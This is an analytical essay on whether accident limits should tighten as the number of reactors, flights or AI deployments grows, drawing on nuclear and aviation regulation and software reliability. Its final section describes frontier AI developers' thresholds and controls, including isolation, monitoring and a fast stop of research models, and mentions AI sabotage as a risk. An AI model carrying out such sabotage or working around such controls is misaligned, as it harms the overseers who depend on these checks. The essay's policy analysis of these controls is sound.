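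These arguments support an equal limit per reactor better than a looser one. Under Britain's upper level for radiation doses from accidents, for example, an accident with a tenth of the dose may happen ten times as often. That seems reasonable for one facility, but the level applies to each facility separately. If an accident at each of 20 modules caused a 20th of the dose, and accidents happened as often as the level allows, the modules' total expected dose would be about 20 times that of one large reactor.

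### One safety calculation, thousands of reactors

The case for equal limits depends on accidents being as small as designers calculate. Lyman (2021), in *"Advanced" Isn't Always Better*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, doubted many of the developers' claims. He assessed reactors cooled by sodium, gas or molten salt, several of them small, and concluded that nearly all offered too little improvement over water-cooled reactors to justify their risks. He argued that new designs should be "demonstrably safer" than existing ones if nuclear power is to expand. He considered the amount of extra protection that regulators require for designs with little or no operating experience to be critical.

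In *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026), nine states, including New Mexico and California, and the District of Columbia made a similar objection to Part 57. They described many of the designs as largely untested and warned against mass-producing them after an expedited review. They objected that applicants could choose their own definitions, design standards and quality assurance programmes, which would leave few objective benchmarks, and that operators could cover several reactors with the same level of financial protection. None of their seven main legal objections concerns the total risk of the fleet, but several matter more as the fleet grows. If the NRC settles a design question for one applicant, it can treat the question as settled for later applicants with the same design. This avoids repeating the review, but it can also repeat a mistake across thousands of reactors.

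Part 57 would also relax several protections for the same reason. The NRC expects qualifying reactors to have less need for a traditional containment building. It would not define an emergency planning zone around them or station a full-time inspector at each site, and it would allow them in population centres. Each of these changes may be reasonable if an accident can't cause a significant dose outside the site. But if the dose calculation is wrong, several layers of protection would be weaker at once at every reactor of that design.

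The proposal has some safeguards against this. Besides the fuel limit, the NRC would require every design to cool itself passively after shutdown and to lose power naturally as it heats up. A company could start construction before receiving a permit only if a reactor of the same design was already operating. That gives some evidence that the design works, but running one reactor for a few years is unlikely to reveal faults that cause an accident once in 1,000 reactor-years.

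Even if the calculations are right, small accidents could be expensive, as Three Mile Island was, and Weinberg's concern about public confidence would still apply. If people react more to the number of accidents than to the amount of radiation released, each of 200 microreactors needs a limit 200 times stricter than that for one large reactor. Nobody has seen how the public would respond to core damage accidents that happened every few years but required no evacuation.

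The number of reactors is a stronger reason to tighten limits on shared failures than on independent ones. In the example with 20 modules, if accidents are weighted by the square of their size, making independent failures ten times rarer would cut the risk by 28%, while making shared failures ten times rarer would cut it by 62%. A regulator could therefore keep the same limit for an accident in a single small reactor and set a stricter one for any event or design fault that could damage many. The second limit would have to tighten as more reactors of the same design came into use.

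## Can anyone check that a stricter target has been met?

A regulator who tightens a limit needs to know whether operators meet it. One way is to count accidents and divide by the exposure. This measures the real system, including faults nobody thought of, but it takes a long time when accidents are rare. The other way is to calculate the rate with a probabilistic safety assessment (PSA). An analyst can do this before construction starts, but the result covers only the failures the analyst included.

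### The rule of three

Suppose an industry has had no accidents in T units of exposure. If the true accident rate is r, the chance of such a clean record is e^(−rT). The highest rate that still fits the record reasonably well is the one at which this chance is 5%:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so rT ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/T

By the rule of three, if T units of exposure pass without an accident, we can be 95% confident that the accident rate is no higher than about 3/T, but we can't conclude that it is zero.

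Confirming a target in this way requires accident-free exposure equal to three divided by the target. For a core damage frequency (CDF) of 1 in 100,000 per year, that is 300,000 reactor-years without core damage, about 15 times the experience of all civil reactors so far. For the European limit of 1.55 accidents per 100 million flight hours, it is 194 million flight hours without an accident to which air traffic management directly contributed.

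The table also includes the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for aircraft systems. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that this limit is reasonable because, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have only about a 10% chance of such a failure in 30 years. Their figures imply that the fleet would fly about 100 million hours in that time.

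| Target | Accident-free exposure needed | Who is flying or running | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 accidents per 100 million flight hours | 194 million hours | All of Europe, at 2003 traffic | 18 years |
| Same | Same | Hungary, at 2003 traffic | 1,300 years |
| Core damage, 1 in 100,000 reactor-years | 300,000 reactor-years | 400 reactors | 750 years |
| Same | Same | 10 reactors of a new design | 30,000 years |
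| One system failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | 1,000 aircraft | 900 years |

These times are optimistic because they assume no accidents during the test. A fleet that exactly meets its target would have three accidents on average in that time, so its chance of having none and passing is 5%. A fleet ten times safer than the target would still fail about a quarter of the time. One accident raises the exposure needed from 3 divided by the target to 4.7 divided by the target.

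Showing that a target has been missed is much easier than showing that it has been met. Ten reactors that each met a CDF of 1 in 100,000 a year would have only a 0.5% chance of any core damage in 50 years. A single accident would be strong evidence against the designer's figure, but 50 years without one would barely support it.

### Fleet size and waiting time

A target that tightens with growth might seem ever harder to check. For an industry as a whole, it isn't. Let A be the number of accidents permitted per year and E the yearly exposure. Under a constant-total rule, the target is A/E, so:

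years needed = 3 ÷ (target × E) = 3/A

Growth in activity does not shorten the wait to confirm a target, because the target tightens as fast as exposure grows. The wait is always three times the average interval between permitted accidents. A country that permits an average of one core damage accident per century needs 300 years without one to confirm that it meets this limit, whether it has 100 reactors with a target of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year or 400 with a target of 1 in 40,000. If the target stayed at 1 in 10,000, a country with 400 reactors could confirm it in 75 years, but only because it would be allowed four times as many accidents.

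Pooling the whole fleet's record hides differences within it. If 390 old reactors and 10 new ones together have a clean record, nearly all the evidence is about the old ones. A regulator who approves a new design because it is supposed to be ten times safer has to rely for decades on the designer's calculation.

### How far to trust a calculation

INSAG, the IAEA's safety advisory group, supported PSA but worried about exaggerated claims for it. Its report *Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (1992) put the 90% uncertainty range for core damage in existing types of reactor at roughly a factor of ten. Centred on 1 in 100,000, that range runs from about 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 300,000. For large releases, the range could span several factors of ten, because analysts had trouble modelling how a containment building fails.

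Those ranges left out a lot. Most PSAs at the time did not cover earthquakes or floods from storms and tsunamis. For such hazards, INSAG found that even estimates of core damage were uncertain by several factors of ten, and thought it meaningless to add them to the other results. Analysts also struggled to account for faults that disable several backups at once, and for the almost unlimited number of wrong actions that operators might take deliberately because they had misread the situation.

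Stricter targets make these problems worse. Analysts commonly ignored groups of events with a frequency below about 1 in 10 million per year. A hundred such groups, each just below the cut-off, would add up to almost 1 in 100,000, which is INSAG's entire target for new plants and a tenth of its target for existing ones. INSAG also warned that calculations rely more on judgement and less on data as the frequencies get smaller. In its IAEA report of 1995, it advised against claiming a total accident frequency much below 1 in 1 million per year, and considered claims below 1 in 10 million very difficult to prove. Westinghouse's figure of 1 in 2 million for the AP1000 is already close to the lowest frequency INSAG thought credible. A limit of 1 in 20 million for each microreactor, which would hold the national total constant in the earlier example, is well below that.

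Practice has improved since then. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) report in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* that the PSA for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland includes 26 earthquake events and runs to more than 10,000 pages. But a longer analysis may still be incomplete. They also report that the NRC's models had missed 30% of the significant warning events at US plants between 2000 and 2010.

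The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) trusted probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) more for comparisons than for absolute figures. This matters because targets that follow growth usually require cuts of a few per cent a year, and no PSA can distinguish a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year from one of 1 in 105,000. A PSA can show more reliably that a second backup pump removes a third of the calculated risk, since many of the errors affect the estimates with and without the pump equally.

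Air traffic planners have a harder task, because controllers and pilots adapt to each situation in ways that are hard to model. Brooker suggested comparing the risks that a new system removes with those it adds. He expected the result to be unclear in many cases, because slightly different assumptions could reverse it. He would therefore use the comparison only to screen out changes that add significant risk, then test the system in simulations with real controllers and pilots, and watch for unexpected problems once it was in use.

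### Learning from accidents that almost happened

Near misses are common enough that a trend can be detected quickly. The British near-miss reports averaged about 90 a year from 1990 to 2003. Chance would usually move a yearly count of that size by no more than about 20% either way, so a lasting rise of a third would show up within a year or two. But no one can work out the accident rate from near misses without knowing what fraction of them end in a collision.

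Nuclear analysts make a similar estimate for each accident precursor, an event that stopped short of core damage. At Fukushima Daini, a few kilometres from the plant that melted down in 2011, the tsunami caused major flooding, but one of four outside power lines survived and the operators kept control. Analysts use a PSA to estimate the chance that each precursor would have ended in core damage. They then add up these chances and divide by the reactor-years:

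estimated CDF = sum of the chances ÷ reactor-years

For example, if there are 50 precursors in 1,000 reactor-years and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage, the expected number of accidents is 0.05. That is a core damage frequency (CDF) of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year.

Wheatley and colleagues applied this method to four groups of countries. For the United States, they used the NRC's published analyses. Elsewhere, they converted each event's score on the international severity scale into a rough chance of core damage. The table gives core damage events per 10,000 reactor-years, with 80% ranges. The last column shows how much the worst accidents add.

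| Region | Reactor-years | Precursors | Estimate without the worst accidents | Added by the worst accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, full history | 4,300 | 347 | 2.5 (1.4–3.6) | 2.3 (Three Mile Island) |
| United States, from 1980 | 3,440 | 327 | 0.6 (0.4–0.8) | – |
| Northern and western Europe, Canada | 5,500 | 171 | 1.1 (0.7–1.5) | – |
| Japan, South Korea, India | 2,800 | 82 | 1.4 (0.7–2.1) | 12.1 (Fukushima, both plants) |
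| Eastern Europe | 2,300 | 54 | 4.8 (3.0–6.1) | 4.3 (Chernobyl) |

US power reactors had no core damage in those 3,440 reactor-years after 1980. By the rule of three, that record alone supports a CDF no higher than about 1 in 1,100. The estimate from precursors is about 1 in 17,000, which is better than INSAG's target for existing plants. Wheatley and colleagues conclude that CDF fell by a factor of about 100 after Three Mile Island, and that experience supports the operators' current calculations of less than 1 in 10,000. They think some plants may be as safe as 1 in 100,000, but their average doesn't demonstrate this for any particular plant.

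The Japanese, Korean and Indian figures show the method's main weakness. The estimate is close to the European one without the Fukushima events, but almost ten times higher when they are included. Frequent small failures provide little evidence about the risk from a rare tsunami. The method also depends on PSA, so a model that underestimates how easily an event could get worse will make the precursor look harmless too. One of the study's four authors worked at the Leibstadt plant, but the study states these limits openly. The method is still the best available check on a fleet, though it can't be used to check a design that has yet to run.

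### Software and the million-year test

Software makes the problem harder because it fails when a particular combination of inputs exposes a design mistake, rather than by wearing out. Engineers therefore can't calculate its failure rate from the known lifetimes of its parts.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software against a strict reliability requirement. They assumed a requirement of no more than a 1 in 1 billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which means an average of 10 billion hours between failures. At that rate, a single copy would run for about 1.1 million years on average before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would take about 114 years. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the software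 meets the requirement would take about three times as long, with no failures.

Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to measure how much rarer failures become as programmers fix bugs, and extrapolate from that trend. Using data from six programs, they estimated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority's answer. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. But if shared mistakes make two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, engineers could test for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and still believe the system was 300 times safer than it was. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program,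 joint failures were far more common than independence would predict.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. If engineers start with no knowledge of a program and it runs for a billion hours without failing, there is only an even chance that it will run for another billion without failing. Even after a developer has succeeded in ten projects out of ten, the simplest statistical model gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next product will miss its requirement. A mathematical proof can rule out many errors, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

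Fixing a bug may introduce a worse one, so strictly the count of failure-free hours starts again with each change. This is also difficult for AI models that developers update often and whose risks are already hard to measure. Aviation regulators avoided the problem by leaving software faults out of the one-in-a-billion limit and requiring good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that if the limit came from an analysis of the risk to the aircraft, it should cover every cause of failure.

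Later authors disagreed mainly about what to do. Ladkin (2005) thought engineers should stop claiming very low failure rates that they can't demonstrate. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replied that reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. The international standard IEC 61508 partly supports both views. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but accepts that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

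Recent work suggests that the original calculations were too generous because they treat each test as independent. A program that handles one input correctly will often handle similar inputs correctly too. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) used a nuclear protection system as its example and found that assuming independence can make the results extremely optimistic. Their companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), found that a long run without failures can even reduce confidence, because the tests may keep repeating the same easy cases.

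Testing works better for systems that act rarely, such as one that shuts down a reactor, because engineers can simulate years of emergencies in a short time. Draft British guidance from 1991 did not let designers assume that such software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. By the rule of three, 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure would confirm that figure with 95% confidence. Plants that needed a lower failure rate had to add a separate system of a different kind.

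Requirements have since moved well beyond that level. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of their own earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reported that the protection system of Sizewell B had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, and that of Britain's proposed EPR no more than once in a billion. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take 30 million simulated emergencies for the older plant and 3 billion for the newer one. They accepted that faster computers had made much longer tests possible, but engineers then have to be sure that the simulator is realistic and that the program checking the answers never passes a wrong one.

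## What is the case against tightening in step with growth?

Regulators might be wrong to set a stricter target even if they could check perfectly whether it was met. More flights at the same accident rate mean more accidents, but that doesn't by itself show that each flight should have to become safer.

### The same risk on every flight

If the accident rate stays constant, more traffic doesn't make any single flight more dangerous, so a regulator who tightens the limit makes today's passengers pay for protection that earlier passengers did without. The benefits of flying also grow with traffic, so if each flight is worth its risk, doubling the number of flights is worth doubling the total risk.

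INSAG answered part of this objection in its 1995 report for the IAEA, which calculated how often a reactor could have accidents if only the risk to one neighbour mattered. The plant could add at most 1 in 100,000 to the neighbour's chance of death each year. An accident that gave the neighbour a dose of 100 millisieverts would carry a 1 in 200 chance of death, so the limit would allow one every 500 years. A plant that ran for 40 years would have about an 8% chance of such an accident. INSAG thought this was probably intolerable, because authorities would have to step in to protect people, and wanted these accidents to be 20 times rarer.

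INSAG therefore based the limit on harm to society. But it applied the limit to each plant and did not lower it as the number of plants grew, so its reasoning doesn't show whether twice the electricity is worth twice the disruption.

The benefits of flying more can justify the extra accidents, but not the omission of a safety measure that growth has made worth its cost. A software correction that would save one life a year in a small fleet would save ten in a fleet ten times the size, for about the same price.

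The FAA already considers total risk when it finds a defect in an airliner. It uses a method called TARAM to decide whether the defect is unsafe and what to do about it, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). A draft of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* gives two guidelines for this decision: a 1 in 10 million chance per flight hour that the defect kills a given person on board, and three deaths over the remaining life of all the affected aircraft. For aircraft with fewer than 150 people on board, the second guideline is instead the equivalent of 0.02 accidents that kill everyone on board.

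Engineers calculate the fleet figure by multiplying the rate by the number of aircraft and the hours each will fly. With 150 people on board, the two guidelines set the same limit if the fleet has 200,000 flight hours left, about what three airliners fly in 20 years. For larger fleets, the guideline on total deaths is stricter, and a fleet ten times the size needs a rate ten times lower. Lundberg had opposed stricter limits for larger fleets because they penalise manufacturers for selling more aircraft. But the FAA's figures are only guidance, and they apply to defects in aircraft already in service, not to the certification of new designs.

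### Families who drive and utilities that burn coal

Safety rules can cause deaths if they make the safer option more expensive. In the early 2000s the FAA planned to require safety seats on aircraft for children under two, who could travel on a parent's lap. *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children* (Newman, Johnston and Grossman, 2003) estimated the rule's effect in the United States.

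They started with 6.5 million boardings a year by children under two and an average risk of 27.7 deaths per 100 million boardings. About 30% of deaths happened in crashes that somebody survived, and they assumed a safety seat would help only in those. In such crashes, they assumed a child in a safety seat was half as likely to die as the average passenger, and a child on a lap was 2.5 times as likely to die as one in a safety seat. On these figures, the rule would prevent about 0.4 child deaths a year.

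If a rule requiring child safety seats on planes led more than about 5% to 10% of the affected families to drive instead, the extra road deaths would outnumber the children saved. Even if no families switched to driving, an extra $200 per round trip would cost $1.3 billion per life saved. Thomas Newman of UCSF said other safety measures could save many more lives for the same money (UCSF, 2003). The FAA had estimated in 1995 that the rule would cause a net increase of 82 deaths per decade.

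Staff at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which wanted the rule, distrusted these forecasts because nobody had good data on when families choose to drive. Their *Analysis of Diversion to Automobile* (2004) examined a period when people did fly less. Between 2000 and 2002, which included the September 11 attacks, US airline boardings fell by 8.3% and travel by car and light truck rose by 4%. Yet road deaths of children under five fell from 539 to 472. This comparison could not have settled the dispute, because a few extra deaths a year would be undetectable among about 500, especially while better use of child seats in cars was reducing the total.

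As flying gets safer, a rule that raises fares is more likely to do net harm. Barnett's latest worldwide estimate, one death per 13.7 million boardings, is about a quarter of the risk that Newman and colleagues used. With their other figures unchanged, the seat rule would cause more deaths than it prevents once as few as about 1% of families drove instead. But this harm comes from the higher fare, so a safety measure that adds a few cents to each ticket will lead hardly anyone to drive instead.

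The alternative to nuclear power has often been coal. According to a 2010 National Research Council study cited in Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*, if coal plants had replaced all 104 US reactors in 2005, air pollution would have caused thousands of extra premature deaths a year.

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, made a preliminary estimate of the years of life lost worldwide because nuclear construction slowed sharply after Chernobyl. They compared the number of plants that exist with the number there would have been if earlier growth had continued. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* gives their figures as 389 fewer plants and more than 800,000 years of life lost per missing plant, or 318 million in total. Makarin and colleagues warned against taking the total literally, and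 they could not estimate how much harm from meltdowns the slowdown had prevented.

The estimate would still be an argument against a limit that stops a reactor from being built, even if it were far too high. A reactor with a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year has about a 0.4% chance of core damage in 38 years. One such accident would have to cause the loss of about 200 million life-years to cancel out a benefit of 800,000. If the benefit were 100 times smaller, the loss would still have to be 2 million life-years, or about 130,000 cancer deaths at INSAG's average of 15 years each. This comparison covers only health, and it doesn't hold if the alternative to the reactor is wind, solar or a safer reactor.

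Supporters of strict limits can fairly reply that an accident caused this slowdown. If the estimate is even roughly right, preventing Chernobyl would have saved far more lives by keeping construction going than by avoiding the radiation.

### An arbitrary total and a late start

A constant-total rule needs a starting total, which usually depends on when the regulator adopts the rule. Yearly airline deaths fell by about two thirds between the 1970s and the 2010s, so a rule adopted in the 2010s would have allowed about a third as many deaths as one adopted in the 1970s. INSAG considered limits on how often accidents of each size may happen, and found that the choice of limit "seems always to be arbitrary".

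Constant-rate rules also start from an arbitrary number. The limit on catastrophic aircraft failures, for example, depends on an arbitrary count of failure conditions. Regulators therefore have a reason to revise the number from time to time, whichever rule they use.

Limits that tighten with growth can also be unfair to latecomers. Rich countries built most of their reactors and airlines when limits were looser. A country that builds its first reactor now may have to meet a core damage target ten times stricter than the one for its neighbours' old plants, though it had no part in the earlier growth.

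A strict limit for new equipment can also keep old equipment in use. Suppose a utility could replace a reactor that has a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year with one at 1 in 50,000. The risk would fall by 80%, but the replacement would miss INSAG's target of 1 in 100,000 for new reactors. If the regulator enforced that target, the utility might keep running the old reactor.

*The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023) found that construction delays in democracies after the accident similarly prolonged the use of older, less safe plants. A later paper by Makarin and colleagues used incident reports to show that reactors running past their planned retirement dates were more likely to have accidents.

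Latecomers do benefit from what others learned from accidents. A new airline can buy modern jets without having lived through the crashes that shaped their design. Regulators can also spread the burden over old and new equipment, as Europe did in air traffic. A regulator could let the owner of a new reactor pay for improvements at an old one, where they may be cheaper. A new reactor with a risk of 1 in 100,000 adds nothing to the total risk if its owner pays to cut an old reactor's risk of 1 in 10,000 by 10%.

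### One accident and everyone else

An accident can also harm companies and customers who had nothing to do with it, and this is the main reason to limit the total. Japan had 54 power reactors before the Fukushima accident in 2011. Three had core damage, but the rest also shut down, and none ran between September 2013 and August 2015. By October 2026 operators had restarted only 15, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). One of them, at the world's largest nuclear plant, restarted only this year (Yamaguchi, *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, 2026). Japan's reactors generated 101 terawatt-hours in 2025 (Power Technology, *Japan’s nuclear restarts hit waste management and licensing hurdles, says GlobalData*, 2026), well under half of what they produced in 2010.

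Germany closed half of its nuclear plants after Fukushima and burned more fossil fuel instead. Makarin and colleagues cite an estimate by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha that the switch cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

The reaction to an accident depends partly on politics, so a regulator can't predict it from the amount of radiation released. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, US fossil fuel companies gave more money to congressional candidates, and members who received it became more likely to vote against nuclear power.

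In aviation, the Boeing 737 MAX is the best recent example. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after flight-control software called MCAS pushed their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had delivered 387 MAXs to 48 airlines and leasing companies, according to Fortune (2019), and regulators grounded them all.

The grounding lasted 20 months. Hartford Business Journal's *Boeing’s 737 Max debacle could be the most expensive corporate blunder ever* put Boeing's direct costs at $20.7 billion, including $8.6 billion in compensation to customers. Customers cancelled 448 orders in 2020, and Boeing dropped another 782 from its backlog because they had become too uncertain, though the pandemic was partly to blame.

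Between the two crashes, the FAA estimated how many crashes and deaths the defect would cause as the fleet grew. Without a software fix, it expected more than 15 further fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over 30 years in a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, according to the House Transportation Committee's final report. That is almost 1,000 times the three deaths in the draft handbook. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the fix, which it expected by July 2019. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft in the five months between the crashes.

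The MAX is better evidence for getting the crash rate right than for limiting the total number of crashes. Spread evenly over the fleet, the FAA's forecast implied only about a 1 in 75 chance of another crash in those five months. The true risk was probably much higher, because the FAA had assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly, which the committee thought far too optimistic. Two crashes in five months among fewer than 400 aircraft would be alarming in an industry of any size. The grounding also covered only one type of aircraft, whereas Japan shut down reactors of every design.

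### Paying once or paying for every flight

Whether growth justifies a lower accident rate also depends on how companies pay for safety. As an illustration, let N be the number of flights that a design makes over its whole life, r the accident rate per flight and L the loss from one accident. Suppose each proportional cut in the rate costs the same. Going from 1 in a million to 1 in 2 million then costs as much as going from there to 1 in 4 million. If the manufacturer pays once for the whole design, the combined cost of safety and accidents is

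a·ln(1/r) + N·L·r

where a sets the cost of safety. Each halving of the rate costs about 0.69a. The combined cost is lowest when one more small cut costs exactly as much as it saves:

a/r = N·L, so r = a/(N·L)

If the number of flights doubles, the best accident rate per flight halves. At the best rate, the expected loss, N·L·r, always equals a, so the expected number of accidents is a/L. Keeping the expected total number of accidents constant is therefore the cheapest choice, even if the public doesn't care how many accidents it hears about.

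Now suppose that the improvement costs money on every flight, with b in place of a:

N·b·ln(1/r) + N·L·r

The number of flights, N, multiplies both terms, so it doesn't affect the best accident rate, which is b/L. Keeping that rate constant as traffic grows is then the cheapest choice, even though expected accidents rise.

Many safety measures involve both kinds of cost, which gives r = a/(N·L) + b/L. Growth lowers the best rate at first, but the rate never falls below b/L.

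The table assumes a loss of $1 billion per accident. The first case has a fixed cost of a = $100 million, the second has a cost per flight of b = $100, and the third has both, with a = $90 million and b = $10. Rates are in accidents per 100 million flights, and accident counts are expected totals over the design's life.

| Flights over the design's life | Fixed cost: rate | Fixed cost: accidents | Cost per flight: rate | Cost per flight: accidents | Both: rate | Both: accidents |
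|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10 million | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| 100 million | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

These results depend on assumptions that often fail:

- Each cut may cost more than the last, because designers make the cheap improvements first. If every halving costs twice as much as the one before and the cost is fixed, four times as many flights justify only half the rate, and accidents double.
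- Growth may come from new designs. If manufacturers double the number of designs and each makes as many flights as before, N is the same for each design, so the best rate doesn't change.
- The manufacturer has to choose a rate before knowing how many aircraft it will sell. If safety raises fares, N also falls, and some of the lost passengers will drive.
- The loss from one accident may grow with the industry. If an accident shuts down every unit, L is proportional to N. With a fixed cost, the best rate then falls with the square of N. With a cost per unit, it falls in proportion to N, so a constant-total rule is best after all.

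### Which costs aircraft and reactors have

Much of the cost of aircraft safety is fixed. Boeing had to redesign MCAS only once, and the correction became more valuable with every aircraft it sold. Other costs recur with each aircraft. In a worked example in the FAA handbook, a manufacturer designs a replacement circuit board once, but airlines have to install it in every aircraft. Training costs also grow with the fleet. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per MAX if pilots could not switch freely between it and the older 737. The House Transportation Committee calculated that requiring simulator training would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million under that contract. That sum was a penalty, not the price of the training, but it gave Boeing a reason to resist a safety measure, and the potential penalty grew with each MAX Southwest ordered.

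The cost of requiring child seats on planes is almost entirely a cost per flight. If twice as many small children fly, the rule costs twice as much and saves twice as many lives. The cost per life saved is still $1.3 billion, so growth in traffic is no reason to adopt the rule.

Much of the cost of making large reactors safe also recurs with each one. Each reactor needs its own containment, backup pumps and trained operators. A second reactor like Sizewell B would have needed most of the same extra safety equipment again. A regulator who weighs costs against benefits plant by plant will reach the same answer for 100 reactors as for 400. Factory-built microreactors would shift more of the cost into the design, which would strengthen the case for a lower accident rate per reactor as their number grows.

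Aversion to large accidents raises L and so lowers the best rate, but by the same amount for any number of reactors. By itself, it therefore doesn't change the result for large reactors. In 1995, INSAG saw no consensus on how to weigh such accidents.

Growth in the number of large reactors justifies a tighter limit on each one mainly if an accident at one shuts down the others, as it did in Japan. A larger fleet then loses more electricity, so it is worth spending more at each plant to prevent an accident. If governments kept sound reactors running after an accident elsewhere, just as they let most airliners keep flying after a crash, much of this reason for tightening the limit would disappear.

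## Do current frontier AI limits apply to each model or to the total?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three leading frontier AI developers, set capability thresholds for their models. If a model can do certain dangerous things, the company has to add safeguards, then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. These companies don't limit the probability of a catastrophe, so a regulator has no such limit to tighten.

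These thresholds apply to each model separately. Growth in use mostly matters later, when the company makes that judgement. Competitors' models also matter then and can lead a company to accept more risk.

### What a model can do

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies and finds capability thresholds in most of them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. Before releasing a model that reaches High, OpenAI must have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At Critical, the framework also requires safeguards during development.

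In September 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This describes what Astra can do rather than how likely an attack is, so it would meet the threshold whether ten security researchers or a hundred million people used it. A nuclear equivalent would be a rule that every reactor above a certain power needs a containment building, with no limit on core damage frequency.

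Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) works similarly. It sets "critical" capability levels for severe harm and, since April 2026, lower "tracked" levels for some risks. The company accepts the risk of any model that reaches none of these levels, however many such models it releases.

Some thresholds contain numbers, but not probabilities. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), models cross the threshold for automated AI research if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause.

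OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all measure at least some dangerous abilities against a fixed point in the past. Google DeepMind compares misuse with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's baseline for known biological and chemical weapons is the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023 as a baseline for new ones. If these baselines moved forward each year, each new model could look harmless compared with the last. Because they are fixed, the thresholds don't loosen as AI spreads, but the later judgement about acceptable risk can still loosen.

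### More users and more copies

Google DeepMind counts the scale of a release among the factors in that judgement, because small private deployments may pose much less risk than large public ones. It also considers how often people have tried to misuse similar models. But the framework has no formula for either factor, so readers can't use it to calculate how much stronger safeguards should be after a tenfold rise in users. A new version needs a fresh capability assessment if it is materially more capable, but a rise in use alone doesn't require one.

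One of Anthropic's thresholds depends partly on use. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. A model with enough autonomy could cross this threshold if companies or governments gave it more access, even if its capabilities stayed the same. Anthropic recommends that the developer then make "a strong argument" that such sabotage will not happen. This standard doesn't change if the number of copies doubles, though the argument may become harder to make.

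OpenAI changes its safeguards as more people and systems come into contact with a model. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. The Japanese report 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes each stage. During research, researchers keep the model isolated from the internet and monitor it. Staff can then use it with access to the internet, internal messages and source code, which OpenAI considers a major change in the danger. Before public release, the company runs more tests because some users will try to cause harm. Each move to a new stage requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards. There is no further stage for a model that grows from a million users to a billion after release.

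Many copies of a model can also run before its release. One of OpenAI's reasons for strict controls on research is that researchers sometimes run bigger systems than the public can, such as the 10,000 agents it set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. The November document's one precise limit is that OpenAI must be able to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but this doesn't limit how often such an order may be needed.

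xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, came closer to a per-unit target in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. It required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the requests that they are supposed to refuse. If a model only just met that rate in everyday use, a million such requests would produce about 50,000 answers, and ten million would produce 500,000. This is a constant-rate rule.

### One company's total

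Anthropic also assesses its models together. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on all its public models and on any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. In each report, Anthropic estimates the remaining risk from each type of threat, gives an overall assessment and explains whether the benefits justify the risk. In the first report, it evaluated a few particularly important catastrophic risks from its AI systems.

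Of the measures in these frameworks, the reports come closest to checking a company's total risk, since new models and wider use should both affect the assessment. But Anthropic has set no maximum for that risk. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally decide whether the risk is acceptable.

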